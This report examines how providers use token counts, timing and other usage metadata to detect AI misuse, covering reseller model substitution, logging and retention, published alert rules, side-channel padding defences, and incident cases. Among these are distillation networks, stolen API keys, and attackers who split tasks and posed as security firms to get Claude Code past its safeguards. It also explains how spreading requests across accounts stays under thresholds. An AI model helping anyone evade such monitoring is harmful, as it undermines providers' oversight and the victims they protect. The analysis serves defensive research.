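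To identify the models, the study sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies pointed to a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini", for example, answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled test with known models, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time.

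The metadata test was cruder. The researchers sent the same questions to the resellers and the official services, and compared how much the response times varied:

ratio = standard deviation at the reseller / standard deviation at the official service

They did this for two sets of questions, which gave 48 comparisons. Response times varied more than twice as much at the reseller in 17 of the comparisons (35%), and token counts did in 10 (21%).

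Instability of this kind could mean that the reseller switches between models, that its servers are overloaded or that it retries failed requests. Zhang and colleagues say that such signals show inconsistency but do not identify the model behind the service, and their results support this caution. Response times were highly unstable for six of the 11 combinations with the wrong fingerprint and for six of the 13 others. As a test for a false model, instability would have had a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 46%, only slightly better than chance.

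Some substitutions made the metadata less variable. One reseller's "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its response time was 69 seconds, compared with 189 seconds for the real GPT-5, and its token counts varied about a third as much. GPT-5's measurements normally vary a lot because it reasons for a long time on some problems and briefly on others. A rule that flagged only unusually high variation would have missed this case.

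Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether exact token counts could therefore show that two services run models from the same family. The method sends 30 texts to both services and compares the input token counts they report. If one service reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and the other reports 19, 27 and 38, the difference is seven every time. This suggests that both divide text in the same way and that the second adds seven tokens of hidden instructions. The score is the share of texts that have the most common difference, which is 100% in this example.

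Chen first tried the method on 12 pairs of models. It perfectly separated the six same-family pairs from the six unrelated ones, and Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725. Chen then tested 12 new pairs. Six gave no usable result because the service limited the number of requests, refused them or left out the token count. Among the other six, the method correctly rejected both unrelated pairs but recognised only two of the four related ones. Balanced accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, though the sample was very small.

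One of the two misses was a pair of dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.433, lower than some unrelated pairs in the first round. The undated versions of the same two models had scored 0.789 in that round. Chen could not determine why the dated pair scored lower. The releases might split text differently, or the services might wrap each message in different hidden text before counting.

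A match is still good evidence that two services process text in the same way, which can help a customer who suspects a substitution. A mismatch doesn't prove that the models are unrelated. Chen also assumed that the services report their counts honestly, but a reseller could change the numbers to hide a substitution.

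## Documentation of what providers log and which alerts they publish

Most experiments so far used data that researchers generated themselves. Model providers have records of real use, and their documentation describes what those records contain and how long the providers keep them. Microsoft and several security companies also publish rules that raise an alert when usage looks abnormal. Documentation is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it shows which patterns companies think are worth acting on.

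### What four large providers record

The most detailed public survey is Ansari's, published in September 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, using documentation saved on 22 May 2026. Vertex AI and Bedrock are cloud services that sell access to models from several developers. The Amazon findings come from a single user guide of about 4,800 pages. Ansari searched the documents by keyword and did not read them all in full, so the survey could have missed some features, but those it lists very probably exist.

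All four providers count the tokens in every request. Anthropic's usage record has separate counts for new input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output. Like OpenAI's, it also shows how much of the output was reasoning. Google returns counts for the prompt and the total, and tracks cached tokens. For reasoning on Google's models, Ansari mainly cites a four-level setting that controls the amount of reasoning but does not measure it. Amazon passes on the counts from the company whose model it is running and adds its own billing data.

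When Anthropic streams a reply, the count of reasoning tokens arrives only at the end, so a customer can't use it to stop a request partway through. Anthropic also offers customers usage reports for each API key, but does not commit in its documentation to anything finer than daily totals.

Every usage record belongs to an account. Ansari distinguishes this from the identity checks that banks perform, since an account may be little more than a login and a payment method. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect identity documents and biometric data, but only in certain circumstances. Google always logs administrative changes to a customer's project, but it logs who accessed which data only after the customer turns that logging on.

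None of the four providers reports how much energy each request uses. Data centres have power meters and graphics cards measure their own consumption, so Ansari attributes the omission to the companies' product decisions. The price of a request doesn't show its energy use, because it also covers infrastructure. In these logs, "compute usage" therefore means token counts and charges.

No provider shows customers which parts of a model handled a request. Many large models activate only some of their components, called experts, for each token, and Ansari suggests that the pattern could distinguish coding from factual recall, for example. The servers already produce this information internally, and it resembles the signal that *RouteScan* used to detect harmful prompts.

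### What "deployable" means

Ansari rates 20 methods of governing AI at the point of use on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and development would take roughly five to ten years |
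| Speculative | The method exists only as an academic concept |

Fifteen methods get the top rating, including token accounting, separate accounting for reasoning and cached tokens, and account identity. Energy monitoring is the only speculative method.

Ansari states that the "deployable" rating covers whether the technology is available, not whether the method built on it is complete. Token accounting is rated deployable because providers already count tokens for billing, so the rating is not evidence that token counts are effective for finding misuse.

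Ansari separately rates how well each of the 20 methods holds up against different adversaries. Only three are "adequate" against the most capable malicious users: token accounting, the accounting of reasoning and cached tokens, and cryptographic signatures on tool calls. Filters that read the model's output are only "partial", and account identity is "inadequate". The three methods more likely earn their rating because they produce records that a user can't forge than because they catch misuse. Ranking token counts above text filters at catching misuse would be hard to reconcile with Zavrak's results on attacked agents. The adversary ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings but none of these.

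Ansari gives two further reasons not to rely heavily on the counts. First, models need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, so a threshold that identifies powerful uses today will miss the same uses later. Second, Ansari rates the accounting of reasoning and cached tokens as only a supporting tool in all four regulatory settings the survey considers, from national law to industry self-regulation, because it makes usage visible but gives no way to control it.

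### When the text is gone

A usage record is more useful if the text it describes still exists. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same period for API customers, with exceptions for enforcement and legal requirements. According to Ansari, Google keeps prompts for 90 days under its standard terms if a classifier has flagged suspicious activity, and for 60 days under special terms for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

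Customers with sensitive data can often arrange for the provider to keep less. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, which requires approval, abuse logs contain no customer content except images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI has a separate category, "system data", for account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. Since Zero Data Retention applies to content, OpenAI can presumably keep token counts longer than the text. For Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, *API and data retention* explicitly exempts usage statistics from zero retention if the customer has enabled metrics logging.

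Once the text of prompts and outputs is gone, usage records can still show when an account's behaviour changed, and perhaps that another account's changed on the same day, but not what anyone asked for. The records are no more informative than before, but they matter more because little else is left.

A provider can also keep a classifier's output after deleting the prompt and reply it was run on. OpenAI includes classifier outputs in its abuse logs and calls them "metadata derived from that customer content". When a classifier flags a chat on one of its commercial products, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. In the last five of those years, an investigator might have only the score and some usage figures. The score would usually be much better evidence of misuse than the token count, because it is based on the text itself.

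In 2026 both companies changed their terms for their most capable models. Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for access to what it calls Covered Models. These include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic also tells customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud that they must turn on retention to use these models, and that the data stays with Amazon or Google.

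OpenAI tried to combine monitoring with privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse is visible only across several interactions, for example when someone repeatedly tests the safeguards or coordinates across accounts. The existing safety systems for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. A new system, Private Safety Processing, automatically compares related interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Two weeks after the announcement, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement after complaints from businesses. Anthropic had announced a system that would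 eventually offer the protections of zero retention.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had ample usage records for these customers, but Anthropic still insisted on keeping the text, and OpenAI built a system to scan it without keeping it. This suggests that they don't consider token counts and timestamps an adequate substitute for the text, although neither has published a comparison. Microsoft also warns that abuse detection in its Azure OpenAI service "may be less accurate" without human review, but it doesn't give a figure.

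### The published alert rules

Published alert rules mostly help customers' security teams notice when someone else is using their company's models or when the company's own software is out of control.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists 29 alerts from Defender for Cloud, the company's security product. Seventeen look for signs of misuse in the text that passes through the model, such as jailbreak attempts, phishing links and leaked passwords. Eight concern how someone gained access, for example through the Tor anonymity network. One looks for unusual tool calls. The remaining three concern volume, and Microsoft labels them all "suspected wallet attack", meaning an attempt to run up the victim's bill.

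Splunk, Datadog and Palo Alto Networks also publish rules based on quantity. Splunk's is *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens*, Datadog's is *Azure AI service high volume of chat requests* (still in beta), and Palo Alto Networks' is *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*. The table compares these rules with the main Microsoft alerts based on usage patterns.

| Rule | Signal | Baseline or threshold | Target | False positives the publisher admits |
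|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, recurring requests | Many identical requests to one AI resource | No figure | Inflated bills | None |
| Microsoft, volume anomaly | Unusual volume of requests and responses | The resource's own history; no figure | Inflated bills | None |
| Microsoft, access anomaly | New IP ranges, login methods or client software | Earlier access patterns; no figure | Stolen access | Valid requests that differ greatly from earlier ones |
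| Splunk | One unusually long reply | Mean plus two standard deviations for each identity | Bulk data extraction, prompt injection, runaway agents | Identities with little history, long summaries, automated jobs with variable output |
| Datadog | Spike in chat requests | No figure | Inflated bills, model degradation, malicious automation | None |
| Palo Alto Networks | Sudden spike in requests | 30-day training period and 10-minute test period; no figure | Inflated bills, disruption of the service | None |

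In wallet attacks, usage history can be more informative than the text. Shiran_H (2025) points out in *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that the prompts look harmless, so a content filter has nothing to detect. For example, a hundred thousand requests for a bedtime story would pass the filter. Microsoft's alert for identical requests relies on more than metadata, because the system needs the text, or at least a hash of it, to tell that two requests match. The third wallet alert, still in preview, applies the volume test to agents.

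Datadog advises analysts who receive an alert to check whether the user was expected to be working with that model and, if not, to investigate the activity around the user and the network address. Both steps require information that a request count does not contain, so a spike alone establishes little. Palo Alto Networks rates its alert as low severity. It also lists a medium-severity variation with an identical description, so readers can't tell how the two differ.

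Splunk's rule is the only one with an exact threshold:

alert if longest reply > mean length + 2 × standard deviation

The rule applies this test to each identity, meaning a person or program with its own credentials. By default, it runs once an hour on 60 minutes of logs, so the baseline comes from the same hour as the suspicious reply, although Splunk calls it the identity's "own historical baseline".

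That reply also counts towards the mean and standard deviation, so an identity with five replies or fewer in the hour can never trigger an alert, however long one of them is. Suppose an identity receives four replies of 300 tokens and one of 30,000. The long reply raises the threshold to about 32,800 tokens, so there is no alert. One more 300-token reply lowers the threshold to 29,500, and the rule raises an alert. Busy identities are instead prone to false alerts, because the more replies there are, the more likely an innocent one is to cross the threshold.

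The rule also flags only replies whose length stands out from others in the same hour. It would miss a stolen login that produced replies of similar length for the whole hour, even if they were all far longer than the real owner's usual replies. A longer baseline that excluded the current hour would be closer to what Splunk describes.

Splunk seems to treat the rule as a weak clue. The rule is off by default, and an alert adds 20 points to a risk score but does not open a case by itself. The rule works only if the organisation logs Claude's full requests and replies, so anyone who can run it can also read the reply that triggered it. The token count therefore serves mainly to choose which replies to read.

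### Why most of the rules are about quantity

When the concern is an inflated bill, heavy use is itself the harm, because the customer pays whether the use comes from a thief with a stolen key, as in several publicised incidents, or from an agent stuck in a loop. False alarms are also easier to tolerate, because a spike caused by a bug in the customer's own software is still useful for the security team to know about.

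Harmful content is different, because a single short reply can be harmful. Splunk comes closest to claiming that its rule can detect malicious content, since it lists data extraction and prompt injection as possible causes of a long reply. But it also lists a runaway agent, and length alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

Providers also restrict heavy use without deciding whether it is malicious. In Ansari's survey, Anthropic's limits range from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of customers to 4,000 for the top standard tier. Anthropic can also reject requests from a customer below the normal limit if their usage rises sharply. This could slow down a thief, but it would also slow down a company whose product had just become popular.

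The published rules are probably a poor guide to how providers look for malicious customers. Providers have reason to keep those methods secret, and Ansari notes that Anthropic does not fully publish its criteria for slowing, suspending or terminating accounts. They may well use token counts internally in ways that no public document describes.

None of the four publishers reports a measured precision or recall for its rules. Splunk's rule passed automated tests on a sample dataset, but those tests check that the software works, not how often its alerts are right. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks assign severity grades without giving error rates. Content-based rules can have the same gap. Ansari found no public accuracy figures for Anthropic's classifier that looks for malicious instructions in screenshots. A customer could estimate the precision of its own alerts by recording whether each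 one turned out to be misuse. Recall would be much harder to estimate, because the customer would also have to find the misuse that never triggered an alert.

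## Incident reports in which usage patterns exposed misuse

Model providers seldom explain how they look for malicious customers, but they publish accounts of some they have caught. The largest cases involve distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

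### The evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It cites several kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions:

| Evidence | Anthropic's account | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Massive use concentrated in a few areas, such as coding and tool use | The use was abnormal |
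| Timing | Synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts | One operator controlled the accounts |
| Payment | Payment methods shared by DeepSeek's accounts | One operator controlled the accounts |
| IP addresses | Correlations between addresses | Which company was responsible |
| Request metadata | Details that led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Which company was responsible |
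| Prompt content | Repetitive prompts, some asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer | The aim was to collect training data |

Synchronised timing can have an innocent explanation, since many companies schedule automated jobs for midnight or the start of the hour. A shared payment method is harder to explain. DeepSeek's exchanges made up only about 1% of the total, so coordination can apparently be noticeable without high volume.

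Anthropic doesn't define "request metadata", but the term must cover identifying details of some kind, perhaps names or email addresses, because a token count can't match somebody's public profile. The attributions to particular companies therefore provide little evidence of how useful output length and latency are.

The text of the requests gives the clearest evidence of their purpose. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. A single prompt like this would be unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Recognising those variations requires the text, or at least something calculated from it.

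Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This fits a company trying to copy the best model available, but many ordinary developers also switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic's post contains no logs or network addresses, and no response from the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them and uses the post to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

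OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site that accepts Anthropic's account. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, including all three that Anthropic had named. At least one of the advisory's dates is a problem, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025.

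### Why a single account can look ordinary

The February figures give a modest average for each account:

16,000,000 exchanges / 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic doesn't say what period these exchanges covered. A programmer using a coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day, so 670 might be a few days of normal work. If 300 accounts each send 100 variations of one prompt, the provider receives 30,000 variations, but no single account stands out, so an analyst has to compare accounts to see the pattern.

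The average also doesn't show how much usage varied between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average. The same overall total could come from 1,000 accounts with 13,000 exchanges each and 23,000 accounts with about 130 each. In that case, a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would catch the accounts behind 81% of the traffic but only 4% of all accounts.

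Later figures confirm that the volume per account varies enormously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. For four of them it gives enough detail to work out a daily average:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
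| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

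Moonshot's case is the hardest to detect from request volume. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because the requests came from real users and each account sent about six a day, neither an account's volume nor the wording of a typical request would look strange.

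The proxy services that sell this access run large networks of fraudulent accounts, and one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Coordination across accounts can therefore reveal a reseller without revealing what its customers are doing. Anthropic says it uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, and separate classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's capabilities.

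The three US agencies also recommend checks on individual accounts. They advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, throughput as high as a whole business's, and heavy use relative to the subscription price. The last check makes sense because, according to the agencies, teams of developers share premium subscriptions. These checks might have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but probably not Moonshot's at six requests a day.

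### Stolen access and sudden bills

Someone who steals a company's cloud credentials can run models at the company's expense. The security firm Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" in 2024. *Resource Hijacking*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, explains that thieves may also sell the access.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports more than 85,000 requests that thieves made to Amazon Bedrock over several months, usually a few hundred a day. But 61,000 of them arrived within three hours on 11 July 2024, almost six a second, and another 15,000 came on 24 July. These two bursts made up about 89% of the total. A volume alert would probably have caught both, but the few hundred requests on a typical day could easily go unnoticed in a busy company's normal traffic.

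The text gave little sign of the theft, as in the wallet attacks that Microsoft describes. About 95% of the prompts involved role-playing, much of it sexual, and one user was apparently a student at a Russian university working on a final project.

Sysdig was already monitoring the thieves, so its data doesn't show how quickly an unsuspecting owner would notice. AWS customers can look up the last 90 days of activity in a basic log, and AWS also sells a monitoring service that looks for anomalous model use. Prompts and replies are recorded only if the customer has turned on a separate log. Thieves who start using models in an account that had no AI applications rarely turn that log on, and Sysdig saw some thieves disable it. These victims may be left with only the metadata in the basic log, which includes the time, model and network address of each request.

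Request volume may be enough to reveal misuse. If a company has never used a language model through its cloud account, its normal volume is zero, and a single request is worth investigating. Misuse is much harder to detect at a company that runs a popular chatbot, because its legitimate volume is high and changes from day to day.

Sysdig first estimated that a thief could cost a victim over $46,000 a day on Claude 2 models, then raised the estimate to over $100,000 for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Actual charges have since reached that level. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases.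 The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Muncaster (2026) gives a higher maximum in its headline, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

Thieves can run up a six-figure charge on a victim's account within hours, so an alert based on a daily total could arrive after most of the charge has accrued. The published rules that check usage every few minutes or every hour are better suited to this kind of theft.

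A stolen API key can do serious harm even when the bill is small. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic doesn't give the volume of requests or explain how it found the key. An intruder who needs help with a few break-ins might use a model far less than someone running an all-night role-playing service.

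### Request rates in a spying campaign

The clearest public case in which a usage pattern seems to have triggered detection is from September 2025, when Anthropic found that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and had split the operation into tasks that looked innocent in isolation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) states that eventually "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection".

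That phrase may mean that Anthropic's systems noticed unusually long or heavy activity, or that the attack's length gave a content classifier more text to flag. The second reading is consistent with Anthropic's response to the campaign, which included improving its classifiers for cyberattacks.

At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second, faster than a person could type them. Anthropic later concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of activity that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work without human help.

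Anthropic also found that Claude took in much more data than it wrote, and treats this as further confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for a human reader. This is a rare example of an incident report that uses length as evidence.

Both measurements are also consistent with many legitimate uses. A software company that runs several coding agents in parallel can easily send a few requests a second, and a model that summarises contracts takes in far more text than it produces. The request rate is good evidence that the requests were automated, but Anthropic had to look at the data, or at what the attackers were doing with it, to know that the data was stolen.

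Anthropic first wrote in an accompanying web post that the attack had involved thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The first version overstated the speed by perhaps a factor of a thousand. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that some cybersecurity critics were sceptical of Anthropic's account more generally.

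Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time, but Google does not say which signal exposed it. The details it gives are about the text of the prompts, which included an instruction about the language Gemini should reason in and covered a wide range of questions, so a content filter could have detected the campaign.

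### Missed cases, false alarms and the role of content

None of these reports separates the contribution of metadata from that of content, and either kind of evidence can lead investigators to the other. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's content classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The investigation that followed uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude.

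Over two weeks in April 2026, the operator of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages while pretending that the senders were human. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible within any single exchange. Volume alone would not have identified the misuse either, because a popular and honest companion app would also produce millions of messages. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the operation.

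Incident reports also can't show how many cases a provider missed. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or novel, and warns that they are not typical. Large, sustained campaigns are probably easier to detect and more likely to appear in such a report. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's wider AI sector.

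The same uncertainty affects claims of improvement. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it detects, so the figures could overstate the reduction if distillers have become harder to detect.

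Anthropic and Google don't say in their incident reports how many innocent accounts they investigated or banned. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate of under 0.1% for Anthropic's distillation classifiers, and adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. If the rate refers to legitimate requests, the classifiers could wrongly block fewer than 1,000 in every million. The rate doesn't cover bans that Anthropic bases on timing, payment methods or other account metadata.

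## Tests against padding, batching and other changes of traffic pattern

Researchers have tested several ways for providers to disguise their packets to protect customers from eavesdroppers. But they have measured almost nothing about how well misusers can avoid a provider's attention by changing their requests.

### Four ways to disguise a stream

**Random padding** adds meaningless text of random length to each message. Cloudflare introduced it in 2024 after the warning from Weiss and colleagues. According to Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, it was the simplest defence the researchers had suggested. Cloudflare put the filler in an extra field, so customers did not have to change their software. In its seven-token example, the two-character token " a" gets 29 characters of filler and the nine-character " southern" gets two, which makes the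 message with the shorter token longer. The example has 47 characters of text and 136 of filler in total. At that rate, a 500-token reply would need about 10 kilobytes of filler, less than a small photograph.

Random padding hides the length of individual messages better than the total length of a long reply, because the random additions partly average out over many messages. It also does not change the number or timing of the messages.

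**Batching** holds tokens back and sends several together. It needs no extra bandwidth, but the text appears in jumps. At 20 milliseconds per token, a batch of five delays its first token by 80 milliseconds, which few readers would notice, while a batch of 50 delays it by almost a second. Turning streaming off, which Microsoft suggests to worried users, sends the whole reply as one batch.

**Packet injection** mixes fake messages with the real ones. It doesn't delay the real tokens, but McDonald and Bar Or estimate that it makes the service send two to three times as much data.

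**Constant-rate sending** transmits packets of one size at fixed intervals, with filler whenever the model has no text ready. Packet sizes and gaps then reveal nothing, although the length of the whole exchange may reveal something. This is the strongest protection of the four, but it delays the text if the rate is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth on filler if the rate is fast. McDonald and Bar Or did not test it, and they prefer injection because it does not delay the text.

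Cloudflare also padded the streams that pass through its AI Gateway, a relay between customers and other companies' models. The company could reproduce the examples that Weiss and colleagues supplied, but found that the attack's accuracy "varied immensely" on other replies and models. It had seen no malicious use of the attack.

More providers made changes after McDonald and Bar Or sent their own warnings in 2025. OpenAI and xAI did so in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral's version works much the same way. Other providers declined to make changes or never answered.

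### How much the defences helped in *Whisper Leak*

McDonald and Bar Or tested three of the defences against their classifiers for conversations about money laundering. Their summary covers one model, GPT-4o mini, on two services:

| Defence | Service | AUPRC without defence | AUPRC with defence | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulated on recorded traffic |
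| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulated on recorded traffic |
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Real padded traffic |

The researchers report reductions of 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. They chose GPT-4o mini for the summary because it was highly exposed and hard to protect, so these figures are close to the worst case. With packet sizes alone, injection cut the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1. It changed the scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku by only about one point. Both models already sent several tokens per message, which left less detail for the fake packets to hide.

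Simulated batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models. GPT-4o mini was an exception, which the researchers could not explain. Batching seems less effective in real services, since the classifiers still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message.

The padding test is the most realistic of the three because the researchers recorded new traffic from Microsoft's service with padding on and off. But its baseline was quite different from the main experiment's. In the main experiment, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the same model without padding, which is lower than its score with padding in the new test. Something other than padding evidently changed between the two experiments, perhaps the mix of conversations, so only the comparison within the new test is very informative.

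McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding weakens the attack enough that it "likely" no longer presents a practical risk with current techniques. Microsoft makes the same judgement in its announcement, without the "likely". Target conversations were far more common in the test than on a real network, so a score of 92.9% in the test can be consistent with a low practical risk.

The main experiment suggests how both could be true. Without padding, the best score for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini was 93.4%, and its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall with 10,000 other conversations for each target. Models with scores of 97–98% had a projected precision of 100% even at 20% recall. A drop from 97.5% to 92.9% could therefore make a useful attack useless. Settling this would require the same projection for padded traffic, which the researchers haven't published. They also work for Microsoft,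 whose fix they were evaluating.

### Services with partial defences

In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues sorted language model applications into seven arrangements. They found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic host themselves, where an eavesdropper sees only packets of several thousand bytes. They attacked only the other six arrangements, so their results don't show how well full defences work.

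Padding often protects only one of the connections a reply travels over. Many companies build a chatbot on another company's model. The chatbot's server receives the padded reply, removes the padding and streams the text to the user, often one token at a time. Popular web frameworks have no padding feature, so this second connection is exposed even when the model's provider padded the first. A relay such as Cloudflare's presumably has the opposite problem, because it can pad what it sends to the customer but not what the original provider sends to it.

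The eavesdropper must first use the victim's application as an ordinary customer and record thousands of conversations along with their traffic. NetEcho searches these recordings for conversations whose traffic resembles the victim's, then uses language models to write a prompt and reply that would fit. The researchers tested it on medical questions and legal clauses, with ten topics in each set and 100 victim conversations for each combination of service and subject.

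| Service | Protection on the observed leg | Topic accuracy, medical / legal | Character similarity of the reply, medical / legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98% / 93% | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 94% / 89% | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's API | About two tokens per packet | 73% / 81% | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Chatbot built on GPT | None; batching on the first leg only | 92% / 89% | 0.85 / 0.86 |
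| Chatbot built on a padded Qwen3 server | None; padding on the first leg only | 92% / 90% | 0.48 / 0.94 |
| Qwen3 API | Varying number of tokens per packet | 87% / 86% | 0.33 / 0.72 |

Guessing would identify the topic 10% of the time. The last column measures how closely the reconstructed reply matches the original, letter by letter, where 1 means identical. The recorded conversations that NetEcho retrieved as a starting point already scored an average of 0.32 for medical replies and 0.42 for legal ones, so the attack added fairly little on the GPT-4o API. On the chatbot built on GPT, which sent its users one token at a time, the attack recovered most of the wording. Sending even two tokens per packet seems to make reconstruction much harder, although the topic remains fairly easy to identify.

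Zhang and colleagues report that NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation and succeeded in 95% of cases. They counted an attack as successful if the similarity, averaged over prompt and reply, reached 50%. But averaged over the paper's three similarity measures, the retrieved examples already scored 0.69 on the medical data and 0.52 on the legal data before NetEcho reconstructed anything. The medical prompts all had the same form, which asked the model to match symptoms to a disease from a list, so any two patients' prompts were already very similar. Many of the successes therefore required little reconstruction, although the leak is real, because the victim's traffic helped to choose the examples.

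The researchers also assumed that the eavesdropper knew which application and model the victim was using, and they took the victims' conversations from the same datasets as the recorded ones. In a harder test, they used 100 legal topics, some of them rare, and about 80,000 recorded conversations, which cost $1,000 to collect. Topic accuracy was still 92% for the chatbot built on GPT and 80% for the API. A general chatbot would be a much harder target than a specialised legal or medical service, where an eavesdropper can guess roughly what people ask.

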